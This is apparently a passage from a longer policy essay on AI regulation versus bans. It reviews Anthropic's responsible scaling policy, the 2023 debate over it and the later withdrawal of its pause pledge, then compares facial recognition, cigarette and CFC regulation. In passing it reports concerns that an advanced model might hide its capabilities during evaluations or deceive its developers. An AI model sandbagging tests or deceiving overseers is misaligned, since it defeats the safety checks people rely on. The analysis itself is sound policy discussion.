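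If a test gave a warning and the safeguards for the next level were not ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. If it concluded that the test had been too cautious, it would write a new one, amend the policy and resume training. If the danger was close, training would stay paused until the company had defined the next level and put its safeguards in place. If the model had already passed the threshold, staff would lock down its weights and executives would decide whether to delete them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

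In the terms used here, this was a real pause. But Anthropic wrote the tests, judged the results and could change the rules with its board's approval. It also reserved the right to loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state was scaling AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. Ordinary competition did not justify loosening them, and a footnote explains that a catastrophic risk from other companies' language models would not make one from Anthropic's acceptable.

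### The exchange of autumn 2023

Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic who had helped draft the policy, defended the approach that October in *RSPs are pauses done right* (Hubinger, 2023). He argued that anyone who wants a pause must have some condition in mind for ending it, and should ask for that condition to go into a scaling policy. In his view, someone with no such condition wants a stop rather than a pause. He sympathised with that position but did not think it was realistic yet, because companies and governments would have to give up value they already had, and they are more willing to give up value they only expect.

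Under Hubinger's plan, companies would first commit to stop scaling when their models reached certain capabilities, and would openly leave the required evidence of safety unspecified where nobody yet knew what it should be. Governments would then turn these commitments into binding law, which he thought would be easy once most companies had signed up, since officials know how to deal with a reckless minority. Before models became able to seize power, researchers would have to learn to read their internal workings well enough to rule out deception. If they failed, the law would block further scaling and companies would have to move their resources into that research.

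Paul Christiano, who had developed the framework with METR, wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) that a very good policy might cut the risk tenfold, but that a durable, enforced global pause covering AI hardware would cut it further. He did not want that pause to be the only option, because it had drawbacks and was politically unlikely. He added that he would have "significant reservations" about the policies if he thought they made regulation harder.

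Holden Karnofsky, who had spent months trying to get such policies adopted, wrote in *We're Not Ready* that the world would pause immediately if it were up to him. Many people thought the danger remote or manageable, but he hoped they could agree to stop under stated conditions. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president. All three defenders therefore had a connection to the policy or the company, but they also wanted governments to impose stricter rules than companies would choose.

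Siméon Campos, who worked on AI standards, criticised the policies on technical grounds in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (simeon_c, 2023). He compared them with practice in dangerous industries, which first decide how much risk is acceptable. American nuclear reactor designs, for instance, must keep the theoretical frequency of core damage below one in 10,000 years. Anthropic had set no such figure. It said an ASL-3 model was "unlikely" to be able to survive on its own in the real world, which Campos pointed out could mean one chance in ten or one in a thousand. He informally asked forecasters and safety researchers he knew for the yearly probability that an ASL-3 system would cause extinction, and they gave figures from above 1 per cent up to 5 per cent. Anthropic had published no estimate to compare with these.

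Campos also objected to what he called the "white knight clause", which lets a company that considers itself responsible break its limits to stay ahead of a worse one. He pointed out that no company considers itself the worse one. METR offered the clause as an option, and Anthropic had adopted a weaker form of it.

Miotti and Wasil (2023) made the political case against responsible scaling policies in *Taking control*. They worked for Control AI, a group founded that October to campaign before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. They quoted Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, who compared "responsible scaling" to "clean coal". They mainly objected that the policies reverse the burden of proof. In other high-risk industries a company must show that its plans are safe, while under a scaling policy it may continue until a test shows danger.

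Some of their objections fit METR's general framework better than Anthropic's document. They wrote that a company need not specify whether it would pause after finding a dangerous capability, but Anthropic had specified this in some detail. Their complaint about the burden of proof was accurate for the models Anthropic was then training, but less so for models at ASL-3 and above. Anthropic could not release an ASL-3 model until experts had tried hard to misuse it and failed, and it expected higher levels to require affirmative evidence of safety.

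Miotti and Wasil wanted governments to prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the American reporting threshold, except in a single international laboratory. Companies could train somewhat smaller models after proving them safe, and the smallest would be unrestricted. So even the campaigners accepted conditional permission for part of the industry. They disagreed with Hubinger about where that permission should end and who should have to prove what.

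In his reply to Campos, Hubinger agreed that the existing policies were insufficient, but he judged them by whether adopting them would make better regulation easier to pass later. Campos expected too little time for later improvements, while Hubinger thought AI's growing economic importance would keep giving legislators new opportunities.

### The legitimation argument

The claim that regulation makes continued development harder to stop applies to these policies in an unusually pure form, because here the rule came from a developer and mentioned stopping. The argument has four premises:

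1. A rule about when development may continue presupposes that it may.
2. Passing the rule's tests reassures the public and legislators.
3. Reassurance weakens support for stopping.
4. The tests cannot establish that the models are safe.

The fourth premise is necessary because, if the tests did establish safety, people would be right to feel reassured and would have less reason to stop development.

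Anthropic's statements support the first premise. It wrote of the more dangerous models that "our goal is not to prohibit development". Campos thought the name "responsible scaling" ruled out the option of not scaling. One commenter on *RSPs are pauses done right* worried that the policies "bake in (and legitimise)" the assumption that the next few increases in scale carry almost no risk of extinction.

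The premise that a conditional rule presupposes continued development is logically weak. Such a rule allows development only if someone meets its conditions, which can be very hard to meet, as in California's law on nuclear plants. Hubinger thought the best route to a complete stop was a scaling policy with thresholds "essentially impossible to meet". Karnofsky added that agreeing to pause in certain circumstances does not mean agreeing to continue in all others. The premise is more plausible when companies write their own conditions. A company that intends to keep scaling is unlikely to choose conditions it cannot meet, and Anthropic could rewrite a test that it found too cautious.

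In support of the second premise, Campos argued that officials would struggle to tell a strong policy from a weak one, because the difference lies in technical details and nobody had quantified the risks. He thought they would probably choose the weak one, since it appears to involve no trade-off between safety and progress. Hubinger told a commenter that he shared the worry about policies that look adequate to governments but are not.

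But a published policy can also alarm people by showing that the company considers mass-casualty weapons a realistic risk of its products, and it gives journalists a promise to check. Christiano valued the policies partly because outsiders could see what a developer planned and argue about whether it was enough. A failed test would be frightening news, but the company would learn of it first, and Anthropic had promised to publish results only after deployment and "where possible".

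There is little evidence for the third premise. *Updates from Campaign for AI Safety* (2023) reported a Control AI and YouGov poll in which 60 per cent of the British public supported a global ban on AI smarter than humans. The poll came about a month after Anthropic published its policy, so the policy had not reassured most voters, although few of them had probably heard of it. Legislators are the more likely audience. Karnofsky argued that if there is strong political support for going beyond what companies want, legislators will treat an industry standard as a minimum, and that if there is little support, a standard that includes conditional pauses is better than nothing. He concluded that the danger of reassurance was fairly low. But he left out the case that matters most to the critics, in which a bill has almost enough support to pass and a little reassurance is enough to defeat it.

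The more important objection to the third premise is that a conditional rule can put in place what a later halt would need. Stopping development at the right time requires a way to recognise a dangerous model and prior agreement on what counts as one. The company must also be able to survive a halt financially and protect its existing models from theft, since a thief could ignore the pause. Anthropic's policy dealt with each of these to some extent. Christiano thought scaling policies would legitimise stopping as well as continuing. He expected them to produce procedures and experience that regulators could use, and to "legitimize the idea that serious precautions can be necessary".

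These preparations would help an authority that wanted to stop models with dangerous capabilities. They would be less useful for enforcing a cap on training computation like the one Miotti and Wasil proposed, because enforcers would need to find chips and measure their use, and a company's tests for biological weapons would not help with that. The policy also did not give any outsider the power to stop a training run.

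Both sides largely accepted the fourth premise. Anthropic called tests for dangerous capabilities a "nascent" field, said that nobody could put a firm upper limit on what a model can do, and described affirmative evidence of safety as "generally not possible today". It also said that a sufficiently advanced model might hide its abilities during a test. Hubinger believed that careful tests could reliably show what a model could do if it tried, but that nobody yet knew how to test what it would actually try to do. A commenter thought even the first claim went too far, because someone might later find a better way to draw out a model's abilities, and by then the model might be in public use.

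A defender can accept that the tests fail to establish safety and still favour them, because they can reduce risk anyway, just as smoke detectors save lives despite missing some fires. In response, critics must argue that the false confidence the tests create does more harm than the tests prevent.

### How much extra development would cancel the benefit

An example with invented numbers shows what that answer requires. Suppose each new frontier model independently has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and testing cuts this to 2 per cent. Two untested models then have a combined risk of 19 per cent (1 − 0.9²), about the same as the 18 per cent (1 − 0.98¹⁰) for ten tested models.

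| | Two models | Ten models |
|---|---|---|
| Untested | 19% | 65% |
| Tested | 4% | 18% |

Testing makes each model five times safer, but almost all of the gain disappears if approval leads companies to build ten models instead of two. An eleventh tested model would make the total risk higher than that of the two untested ones. Christiano hoped that a very good policy would reduce risk tenfold, but building about 21 models would cancel out even that reduction.

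The result depends on how many models companies would have built without the policy. If they would have built two, the critics are right to compare a risk of 19 per cent with one of 18. If they would have built ten, testing cuts the risk from 65 per cent to 18. The second comparison is probably closer to the truth, because no authority was preparing to stop development in autumn 2023.

The critics need only claim that the policy made a halt less likely, not that a halt was otherwise certain. Suppose testing only halves the risk of each model, to 5 per cent. Ten tested models then carry a combined risk of 40 per cent. Without the policy, either there is a halt after two untested models, with a combined risk of 19 per cent, or companies build ten, with a combined risk of 65 per cent. A policy that rules out a halt therefore increases the overall risk only if the chance of a halt without it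 was above about 54 per cent. Few people in 2023 would have put that chance anywhere near so high.

The example overstates the benefit of testing in one respect, because it treats the models' risks as independent and equal. If every model has the same flaw and the tests miss it, testing the tenth model adds little to testing the first. Later models will also be more capable, so a policy that lets companies reach them sooner may do more harm than the number of models suggests. But a temporary halt only postpones the remaining models unless safety research makes progress in the meantime.

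### From the Bletchley summit to the withdrawal of the pledge

The British government had put "responsible capabilities scaling" on the agenda for the November 2023 summit. Control AI campaigned to keep it out of the final statement and flew a blimp over the event, according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*. Control AI's *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling* claims that the group reversed the endorsement and that the prime minister declined to use the term even when asked. This is the group's account of its own success, and it may overstate its influence on a statement that many governments had to agree on.

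The practice spread without the term. *On the UK Summit* reports that the biggest laboratories, "even Meta", all published safety policies at the government's request, and it welcomes the chance to compare them and press for stricter ones. If Control AI's aim was to stop companies from managing their own risks under their own rules, it had won only the argument about wording.

Anthropic meanwhile made its promise more flexible. Under the second version, from October 2024, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a dangerous threshold first, since Anthropic's models would then add little to the danger. Commenters under *RSPs are pauses done right* pointed out that this reversed the first version's footnote about other companies' models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the May version, still describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy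 models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

The third version, effective on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old rule as a binary trigger that would have stopped training unless the company could be certain of safety. A board member wrote that Anthropic preferred more flexible responses over "tying [ourselves] to the mast". A pause remained possible, but according to Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This resembles the "surgical pause" of the September 2023 forum debate, because the length of that pause also depended on how far ahead the leader was.

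Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces the old pledge with recommendations for the whole industry, a "Frontier Safety Roadmap", and regular risk reports with rules for external review. Anthropic (2026) presented these as ways to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The company issued three further versions by the end of May 2026, according to its own list.

Anthropic cited competition as its reason. Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, reports that the company said the industry had not reached the consensus on risks it had hoped for. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the world might be less safe. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

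This is the reasoning of a firm in a prisoner's dilemma, and it may well be sincere. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023. Since then it had become less hopeful that others would follow. Hubinger's plan also depended on other companies following, and by early 2025 a reviewer of his post no longer saw a likely way to get reasonable policies from 80 per cent of companies in time. The reviewer thought voluntary policies should not be called "pauses done right", although government-enforced policies might deserve the name.

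Critics went further and concluded that the pause had never been serious. In a later interview quoted under Hubinger's post, Karnofsky said of a promise to pause regardless of what competitors did, "That was never the intent". His account is hard to reconcile with what the company wrote at the time. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its 2023 response to the British government, Anthropic said it was adopting the policy "unilaterally" and called the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. The promise won Anthropic credit for about two and a half years, and the company withdrew it for a reason it could have foreseen.

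The withdrawal supports Miotti and Wasil's complaint that nobody could enforce the policies. It is weaker evidence for the legitimation argument, because Anthropic would have had little reason to remove the pause from a policy that was only permission to continue. The company apparently thought the promise to pause might one day become a burden.

### What the policies could have displaced

No government supported the strictest proposal in autumn 2023, Miotti and Wasil's global cap on training, and a summit statement could not have imposed it. Christiano believed that where people were discussing scaling policies, the likely alternative was less action. If he was right, the policies did not displace a ban. They may still have reduced the chance that governments would agree on limits at a later summit, but this is speculation.

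Anthropic publicly called for every frontier developer to adopt a policy like its own, including in its published advice to the British government. At the time, it presented this as an alternative to an immediate pause. Explaining the policy on a podcast in October 2023, Dario Amodei said that pausing indefinitely or for a fixed period "doesn't make much sense to me either". No comparable record exists of what developers told officials privately before the summit, so this case gives little sign of a gap between public and private positions. Anthropic's approach does match a tactic that experts described to Wei and colleagues a few months later, in which companies offer their own safety policies as a template for the law.

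*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes responsible scaling policies and similar frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Hubinger's prediction that voluntary commitments would lead to law was therefore partly right. But he had wanted laws that would block scaling until a developer could show that it understood its models, and the EU's Act, at least, sets no such condition. A law that only holds a developer to its own framework also requires no more than the developer is willing to promise, and Anthropic removed its most demanding promise within two and a half years.

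No government had imposed the cap by then, and developers had gone on training larger models. Anthropic did pause some higher-risk training for several weeks in the summer of 2026, after withdrawing the pledge. The conditional pause failed because Anthropic was unwilling to stop while its competitors continued. A law binding all of them to the same commitment would have removed that reason, so in this case the lack of regulation did more to end a commitment to pause than any regulation had.

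## Facial recognition, cigarettes and CFCs: three earlier choices between regulation and a ban

The AI cases are too recent to show how regulation affects the chances of a ban over a decade or more, but some older disputes have lasted that long. Makers of facial recognition software, cigarettes and the refrigerant chemicals called CFCs all asked for or accepted regulation while others proposed a ban. The outcomes differed. More than a dozen American cities banned their agencies from using facial recognition, though some places later loosened their bans. Congress prohibited the agency that regulates cigarettes from banning them. Governments that had agreed to halve CFC production decided less than three years later to end it.

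### Microsoft's request and the cities' bans

Facial recognition software compares a picture of a face with stored pictures. A phone compares its owner's face with a single stored one, while police compare an unknown face with a database of millions. The campaign for a ban was mostly about police searches.

In July 2018 Microsoft, which sold facial recognition software, asked Congress to regulate the technology. The request, in Microsoft's *Facial recognition technology* (2018), came weeks after public anger over the company's contract with the US immigration agency, which Microsoft said did not involve facial recognition. Its president, Brad Smith, wanted a bipartisan expert commission and listed eight questions for lawmakers on issues such as human oversight, minimum accuracy, notices in shops and consent. None was about whether police should be allowed to use the technology at all. Smith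 argued, as AI developers later would, that if a few companies changed their practices, governments would buy from the others, so only the law could solve the problem. He added that Microsoft had already turned down some customers.

Within three weeks, Woodrow Hartzog and Evan Selinger replied in *Facial Recognition Is the Perfect Tool for Oppression* that the country needed a ban. Hartzog is the law professor who later warned the Senate about half-measures on AI, and Selinger is a philosopher at the Rochester Institute of Technology. Smith had mentioned that Microsoft called for a national privacy law in 2005. In the full essay, which Pyr (2018) reposted on a Brazilian marketing site, Hartzog and Selinger pointed out that Congress had still not passed one thirteen years later. They argued that if rules for facial recognition took as long, police would have built the system before the rules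 arrived.

Hartzog and Selinger also thought that good rules would fail even if they came in time. Faces are hard to hide, and cameras can capture them from a distance. Governments already hold driver's licence photographs and mugshots, and cameras are already on streets and police uniforms. A few lines of code can turn a database built for one purpose into a live search of everyone who walks past. Rules about consent, notice and storage leave all this in place, so they wanted a ban like the one in the landmine treaty, alongside general privacy regulation.

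In BuzzFeed News' *Don't Regulate Facial Recognition. Ban It*, Evan Greer of the campaign group Fight for the Future argued that companies asked for regulation, and then helped to write it, to avoid "the real debate" about whether to allow the technology. Critics made the same substitution claim against OpenAI about four years later.

Banning facial recognition was a realistic option, because legislators were passing bans. On 14 May 2019 San Francisco's supervisors voted 8 to 1 to stop city departments from using it, according to VentureBeat's *San Francisco first in nation to ban facial recognition software* (2019). Catherine Stefani, who cast the dissenting vote, thought the amendments had not addressed her concerns about public safety. The sponsor's fact sheet, *“Stop Secret Surveillance Ordinance” & Facial Recognition Ban*, shows that the same ordinance regulated other surveillance technology,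 which departments could acquire if they wrote a policy for its use and submitted to audits.

Fifteen months later, *The Case for Banning Law Enforcement From Using Facial Recognition Technology* (Selinger and Hartzog, 2020) listed thirteen cities with bans, in California, Massachusetts and Maine. California, Oregon and New Hampshire also had moratoria on facial recognition in police body cameras. The city bans covered government agencies, so companies could keep developing the software and selling it elsewhere.

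Companies meanwhile promoted milder laws. Rodrigo Ochigame's essay in The Intercept contrasts the city bans with Microsoft's lobbying, "most notably in Washington state", for a law requiring tests for bias and similar technical adjustments. In September 2019, Common Dreams reported campaigners' anger at Amazon for drafting its own rules. MuckRock's *As facial recognition begins to face regulatory scrutiny, industry and privacy advocates* described such frameworks as an attempt to outpace local legislation.

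On 31 March 2020, Washington State's governor signed the facial recognition law Microsoft wanted. State and local agencies must prepare a detailed accountability report before they develop, buy or use the technology, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2020). Companies must let independent testers check their software for accuracy and bias. The statute permits ongoing surveillance with a warrant or in an emergency, although the sponsor's announcement, Washington Senate Democrats' *Governor signs facial recognition regulations into law* (2020), describes the law as prohibiting it.

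The law's sponsor, Senator Joe Nguyen, was a Microsoft employee. Biometric Update's *Washington State restricts facial recognition use with passage of Microsoft backed law* reports that Smith praised the law as "an early and important model". The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the state's sheriffs and police chiefs all opposed it, the ACLU for roughly the opposite reasons to the sheriffs and police chiefs. People wronged by an agency cannot sue under the law.

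Nguyen's job was a conflict of interest, but many of Washington's part-time legislators have other employers, so the job does not prove that Microsoft wrote the law. Microsoft also took the same position in public as in private, openly supporting this kind of rule and lobbying for it. The law also did not prevent a ban. In June 2021, a month before it took effect, the council of King County, which includes Seattle, banned county agencies from using facial recognition.

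The companies then stopped selling facial recognition to American police, though no law required it. In the second week of June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM said it would no longer offer "general purpose" facial recognition, and Amazon barred police from using its software for a year (EPIC, *Tech Companies Pull Back on Face Surveillance*, 2020). Amazon hoped the year would give Congress time to write "appropriate rules" (Fortune, 2020). Microsoft followed, with Smith promising not to sell the technology to police departments "until we have a national law in place, grounded in human rights" (Vanian, *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police from using its facial-recognition*, 2020).

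Microsoft promised to pause sales to police until the technology was regulated. A mild federal law would have reopened the market, so anyone who wanted police to go without the technology had a reason to hope that Congress would pass nothing. Congress did not pass a mild law. It also did not pass a strict bill introduced that month, which would have banned federal use and withheld some funds from states and cities without their own moratoria. Amazon extended its halt indefinitely in 2021. IBM returned to the market in 2023 with a British government contract worth £54.7 million, according to Biometric Update's *IBM facial recognition contract provokes debate on specifics, and ‘general purpose’ fear*. Whether that broke IBM's 2020 pledge depends on what the company had meant by "general purpose".

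The pauses also left a gap for less cautious sellers, as Smith had predicted in 2018. Selinger and Hartzog say Clearview AI, which had scraped three billion faces from the internet, was glad to fill it.

Some of the bans did not last. Virginia passed one of the strictest in 2021, and the next year the Washington Examiner's *Regulate facial recognition, don't ban it* reported that legislators were about to lift it. The article attributes similar plans elsewhere to fears of rising violent crime. Virginia replaced its ban with regulation that included an accuracy standard. The pressure for this came from people who wanted the police to have facial recognition, and developers' requests for rules explain at most a small part of the change.

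### Whether rules made the technology normal

Hartzog and his co-authors have since worked out how a permissive law could undermine a later ban. *Privacy Nicks* (2024), a law review article, starts from the fact that privacy law relies on social norms to decide what counts as a violation. As people get used to surveillance by doorbells, glasses and watches, they expect less privacy, so the law protects less of it and permits more surveillance. The small intrusions the law ignores therefore weaken its response to large ones. In *Normalizing Facial Recognition Technology and The End of Obscurity*, Hartzog applies this argument to seemingly harmless uses of facial recognition and concludes that only prohibition can stop this loss of protection.

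This mechanism is plausible and more precise than the general claim that regulation reassures people, but the American record supports only part of it. In 2020 Selinger and Hartzog cited research finding that at least one in four state or local police departments could already run face searches, and complained that no comprehensive regulation existed. The technology had spread without rules to make it look approved. Phones, airports and criminal investigations seem to have done more to familiarise people with it than Washington's accountability reports, which agencies did not have to write until July 2021.

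Part of the mechanism could carry over to AI. Courts judging negligence often ask what a careful company in the same business would do, so if every developer runs the same few tests before training larger models, those tests may become the legal standard of care. A statute with a fixed compute threshold does not depend on industry practice in this way.

Hartzog himself limits the argument. In his earlier essay *Amazon Needs to Stop Providing Facial Recognition Tech for the Government*, he called consent rules and restrictions on use "comforting half-measures", but accepted that cars, databases and the internet were worth keeping under rules that tolerate reasonable risk. He singled out facial recognition because the technology's most advertised benefits require the oppressive infrastructure. For example, cameras can find a missing child in a crowd only if they scan everybody. Frontier AI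 is not obviously like that, since a model can help with programming without being able to help with a biological weapon, at least if its safeguards hold. Hartzog's 2023 advice to the Senate makes a similar distinction, with licences for most AI systems and bans for the worst.

### The European Union's prohibition and its exceptions

In January 2020 the European Commission was considering a temporary ban on facial recognition in public places. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google's parent company Alphabet, supported the idea at a conference in Brussels, while Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared a ban to using a meat cleaver where a scalpel would do, according to The Japan Times (2020). SC Media's *Alphabet CEO supports EU push to temporarily ban facial recognition in public* quotes Smith as saying "you don't ban it if you actually believe there is a reasonable alternative". He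 mentioned the technology's use in reuniting missing children with their families.

This is close to the test that the good-faith explanation needs. In 2018 Smith had argued that Microsoft could not solve the problem alone because competitors would keep selling facial recognition. An EU-wide ban would have bound those competitors too, yet he opposed it. He may well have been right about the benefits he cited, but fear of less scrupulous rivals does not explain his position. Pichai's support for a temporary ban is weaker evidence than it looks, because Google had little to lose from one. It had already promised not to sell facial recognition for surveillance until it had dealt with possible abuse.

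The Commission dropped the idea within a month. Its white paper of 19 February 2020 omitted the moratorium that had appeared in a leaked draft, as Statewatch's *EU backtracks on plans to ban facial recognition* reports. The AI Act it proposed in April 2021 prohibited police from using live facial recognition in public, with exceptions for certain searches, threats and crimes.

The European Parliament then voted to remove the exceptions. Its position, passed on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions, would have banned everyone from using live biometric identification (recognising people by bodily features, usually the face) in publicly accessible places. Members rejected centre-right amendments that would have let police use it in special cases, and a complete ban on this AI application had majority support in Parliament for six months.

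The member states' governments wanted their police to keep the tool, and the December 2023 compromise restored the exceptions. Article 5 of the adopted Act prohibits live identification in public for law enforcement unless it is strictly necessary for one of these purposes:

- searching for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
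- finding a suspect in one of sixteen kinds of serious crime that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

A judge or an independent authority has to approve each use beforehand, or within 24 hours in an emergency. A country can use the exceptions only if it passes a national law that allows them, so live use by its police is completely banned until it does. Even a country that legislates for every exception permits live use only under strict conditions. This amounts to licensing for the police, with a ban as the default.

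The prohibition has applied since 2 February 2025 and was still in force in 2026. It covers only "real-time" systems. The Act treats searches of recorded footage as high-risk and requires authorisation for them. In spring 2025, Hungary passed a law allowing police to use facial recognition against people who attended banned assemblies, including Budapest Pride. Attending a march is not among the sixteen crimes. Whether the Hungarian law breaks Article 5 depends partly on how soon after the event the police run the search.

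Other prohibitions in Article 5 are firmer. Nobody may build a facial recognition database by scraping pictures indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras, which was Clearview's business. Employers and schools may not use AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons.

So the AI Act, which regulates AI in general, including the general-purpose models that OpenAI sells, also contains outright bans. Those bans became law as part of regulation, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that legislators must choose between regulation and a ban. The strict version of the ban still failed. Microsoft had opposed a ban from the start, but governments had their own reasons for wanting the exceptions. AI developers may find similar allies, because a government that wants the strongest models for its army or intelligence services has reason to ask for exceptions to a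 ban on training, whatever the developers want. The AI Act already excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

### Cigarettes: a regulator that may not prohibit

In 1996 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried to regulate cigarettes as devices for delivering nicotine. The tobacco companies sued, and in 2000 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 against the agency in *FDA v. Brown & Williamson*. The majority reasoned that the law allows the agency to leave a drug or device on the market only if it is safe for its intended use. The FDA had itself found cigarettes deadly, so it would have to ban them if they fell under that law. The majority concluded that Congress had plainly never wanted a ban, and that the agency therefore had no authority over cigarettes.

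This left cigarettes with no federal safety regulator, because existing law offered only a ban or nothing. Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro and the largest American cigarette company, supported a new law that would let the FDA regulate cigarettes without banning them, and negotiated the text with anti-smoking campaigners. Its main competitors opposed the bill and called it the Marlboro Monopoly Act. Patricia McDaniel and Ruth Malone, public health researchers who read Philip Morris's internal documents, concluded in 2005 that the company hoped regulation would make it look legitimate and improve its position in lawsuits. Those documents, which have no available equivalent in the AI cases, support the legitimation claim as an account of what the company wanted.

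Congress passed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act in June 2009. The Act gave the FDA power to regulate ingredients, warnings and marketing, and to set standards for the product itself. Section 907 prohibits the agency from banning all cigarettes or any of several other classes of tobacco product, and from requiring companies to reduce nicotine to zero, leaving those steps to Congress.

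The clause put the critics' worst fear about AI regulation into law, but it did less to prevent a ban than it seems to. The FDA had not asked for a ban in 1996, and the Supreme Court had since held that it had no authority to impose one. Congress was not close to passing one either, with about a fifth of American adults smoking. Another part of the Act leaves states and cities free to prohibit sales. Beverly Hills ended nearly all tobacco sales in 2021, and the Massachusetts town of Brookline has forbidden sales to anyone born in this century.

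Lobbying and political caution have also kept the agency from making much use of the strict powers it does have. In 2022 it proposed to ban menthol cigarettes, which the Act allows, but the federal government withdrew the proposal in January 2025. That same month the FDA proposed to cap nicotine at 0.7 milligrams per gram of tobacco, roughly 95 per cent below the usual level and probably too little to sustain addiction. The clause permits even a cut this deep, but the FDA proposed it more than fifteen years after the Act.

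The Act supports the entrenchment claim better. Cigarettes on sale on 15 February 2007 can stay on the market without the agency's permission, while a new product needs authorisation or proof that it is substantially equivalent to an older one. Restrictions on advertising also tend to preserve existing market shares, which benefits the market leader. The pause proposed in March 2023 would similarly have treated GPT-4 differently from its successors.

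To prevent false reassurance, the Act bars companies from telling consumers that the FDA has approved a cigarette or that regulation makes it safe. AI legislators could easily copy this provision. Regulation may have helped Philip Morris's reputation, but smoking kept falling, from 20.6 per cent of adults in 2009 to 11.6 per cent in 2022 in government surveys. The yearly decline was slightly faster than the average since the 1960s, although taxes and e-cigarettes account for some of it.

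### CFCs: from a partial cut to a ban

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were cheap, stable chemicals used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. Producers and users fought further rules, and DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's supply, stopped most of its research on substitutes at the start of the 1980s.

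In September 1986 the American CFC industry's lobby group accepted international limits on the growth of production, and DuPont endorsed worldwide limits days later. British scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica the year before, and environmentalists were suing to force the US government to act. A purely American rule would have left European and Japanese producers free to take the market, so the companies wanted a rule that bound their rivals too. They were in much the position that AI developers describe, and their request fits the good-faith explanation reasonably well.

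American diplomats went into the treaty talks proposing to cut CFCs by about 95 per cent over time, which the industry thought far too much. The Montreal Protocol, which governments signed in September 1987, required industrial countries to freeze consumption, then cut it by a fifth from mid-1993 and by half from mid-1998. A campaigner for a ban could have argued that regulation had clearly taken the place of a ban, since industry had accepted regulation at the right moment and a near-complete phase-out had been reduced to a cut of half.

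Six months later, three US senators reminded DuPont that it had promised in 1975 to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they were a danger to health. Its chairman refused to stop production on 4 March 1988, writing that the science did not point to a need for dramatic reductions. On 15 March a panel of more than a hundred scientists reported that ozone was thinning over the northern hemisphere as well, and found strong evidence that CFCs had caused the Antarctic hole. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

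Governments tightened the treaty twice in the next few years.

| Agreed at | Required cut in the main CFCs, industrial countries |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | 50% from July 1998 |
| London, 1990 | 100% by 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 100% by 1996 |

Developing countries had until 2010 to phase out CFCs, and a few essential uses, such as asthma inhalers, stayed legal for longer. The treaty's design made it possible to act this quickly. Article 6 requires a scientific review at least every four years. After a review, a two-thirds majority can tighten the cuts for substances already covered, and the new schedule binds every member without further ratification. Members also had to restrict trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty, so producers could not easily avoid the rules by moving to one of those countries.

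DuPont lost little from the ban on CFCs because they brought in only about 2 per cent of its revenue and it expected to sell the more expensive substitutes. Its reversal may have been motivated by conscience or commercial interest, but the ozone layer benefited in either case. Like regulation, a ban can entrench a large producer if that producer also owns the replacement.

### When regulation leads to a ban

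These three cases show that regulation sometimes ends in prohibition and sometimes does not, and the differences between them suggest why. They are too few to show how often it does, and someone else could choose different cases.

| | Substitute for the product | Can the rules tighten without a new law? | Who had to comply | Prohibition ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition (US) | Slower police work | No | Hundreds of agencies, many sellers | No |
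| Facial recognition (EU) | Slower police work | No; yearly review of the bans | Police in 27 countries | No |
| Cigarettes | E-cigarettes, in part | Yes, short of a ban | A few large companies | Yes, for the FDA |
| CFCs | New refrigerants | Yes, up to a ban | A few large companies | No |

The CFC precedent applies least well to AI when it comes to substitutes. Other chemicals could keep food cold, but a developer that sells a more capable model has nothing equivalent to offer if the law forbids the capability. Existing models might be a good enough substitute for many customers, but they are a poor one for investors who paid for the development of better models. CFCs brought in 2 per cent of DuPont's revenue, which the company could give up. OpenAI and Anthropic sell little besides AI models, so a ban on larger ones threatens their main business, as a ban on cigarettes would have threatened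 Philip Morris's. Google and Microsoft are closer to DuPont's position because they have other large businesses, which also made it easier for Microsoft to stop selling facial recognition to police.

The small number of companies is more encouraging for those who want an AI ban. Few can afford a frontier training run, and they depend on even fewer chipmakers, so enforcers would have a short list to watch. City bans on facial recognition, by contrast, restricted buyers but not sellers, and another supplier was always available. But AI models, unlike CFCs, can be copied, and closing a developer's data centre does not recall weights it has already published. Falling training costs would also lengthen the list of companies over time.

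An AI treaty could most directly copy the Montreal Protocol's process for tightening its own rules. It could start with a high compute threshold and let a majority of members lower it after each scientific review. But a majority could also use that power to raise the threshold. The Protocol's members tightened its rules because measurements kept showing worse damage to the ozone layer. AI has no equivalent measurements. Tests for dangerous capabilities come closest, but a disputed result gives reluctant governments a reason to wait. Scientists also measured the ozone damage while there was still time to repair it, whereas the people most worried about superintelligence expect no such warning.

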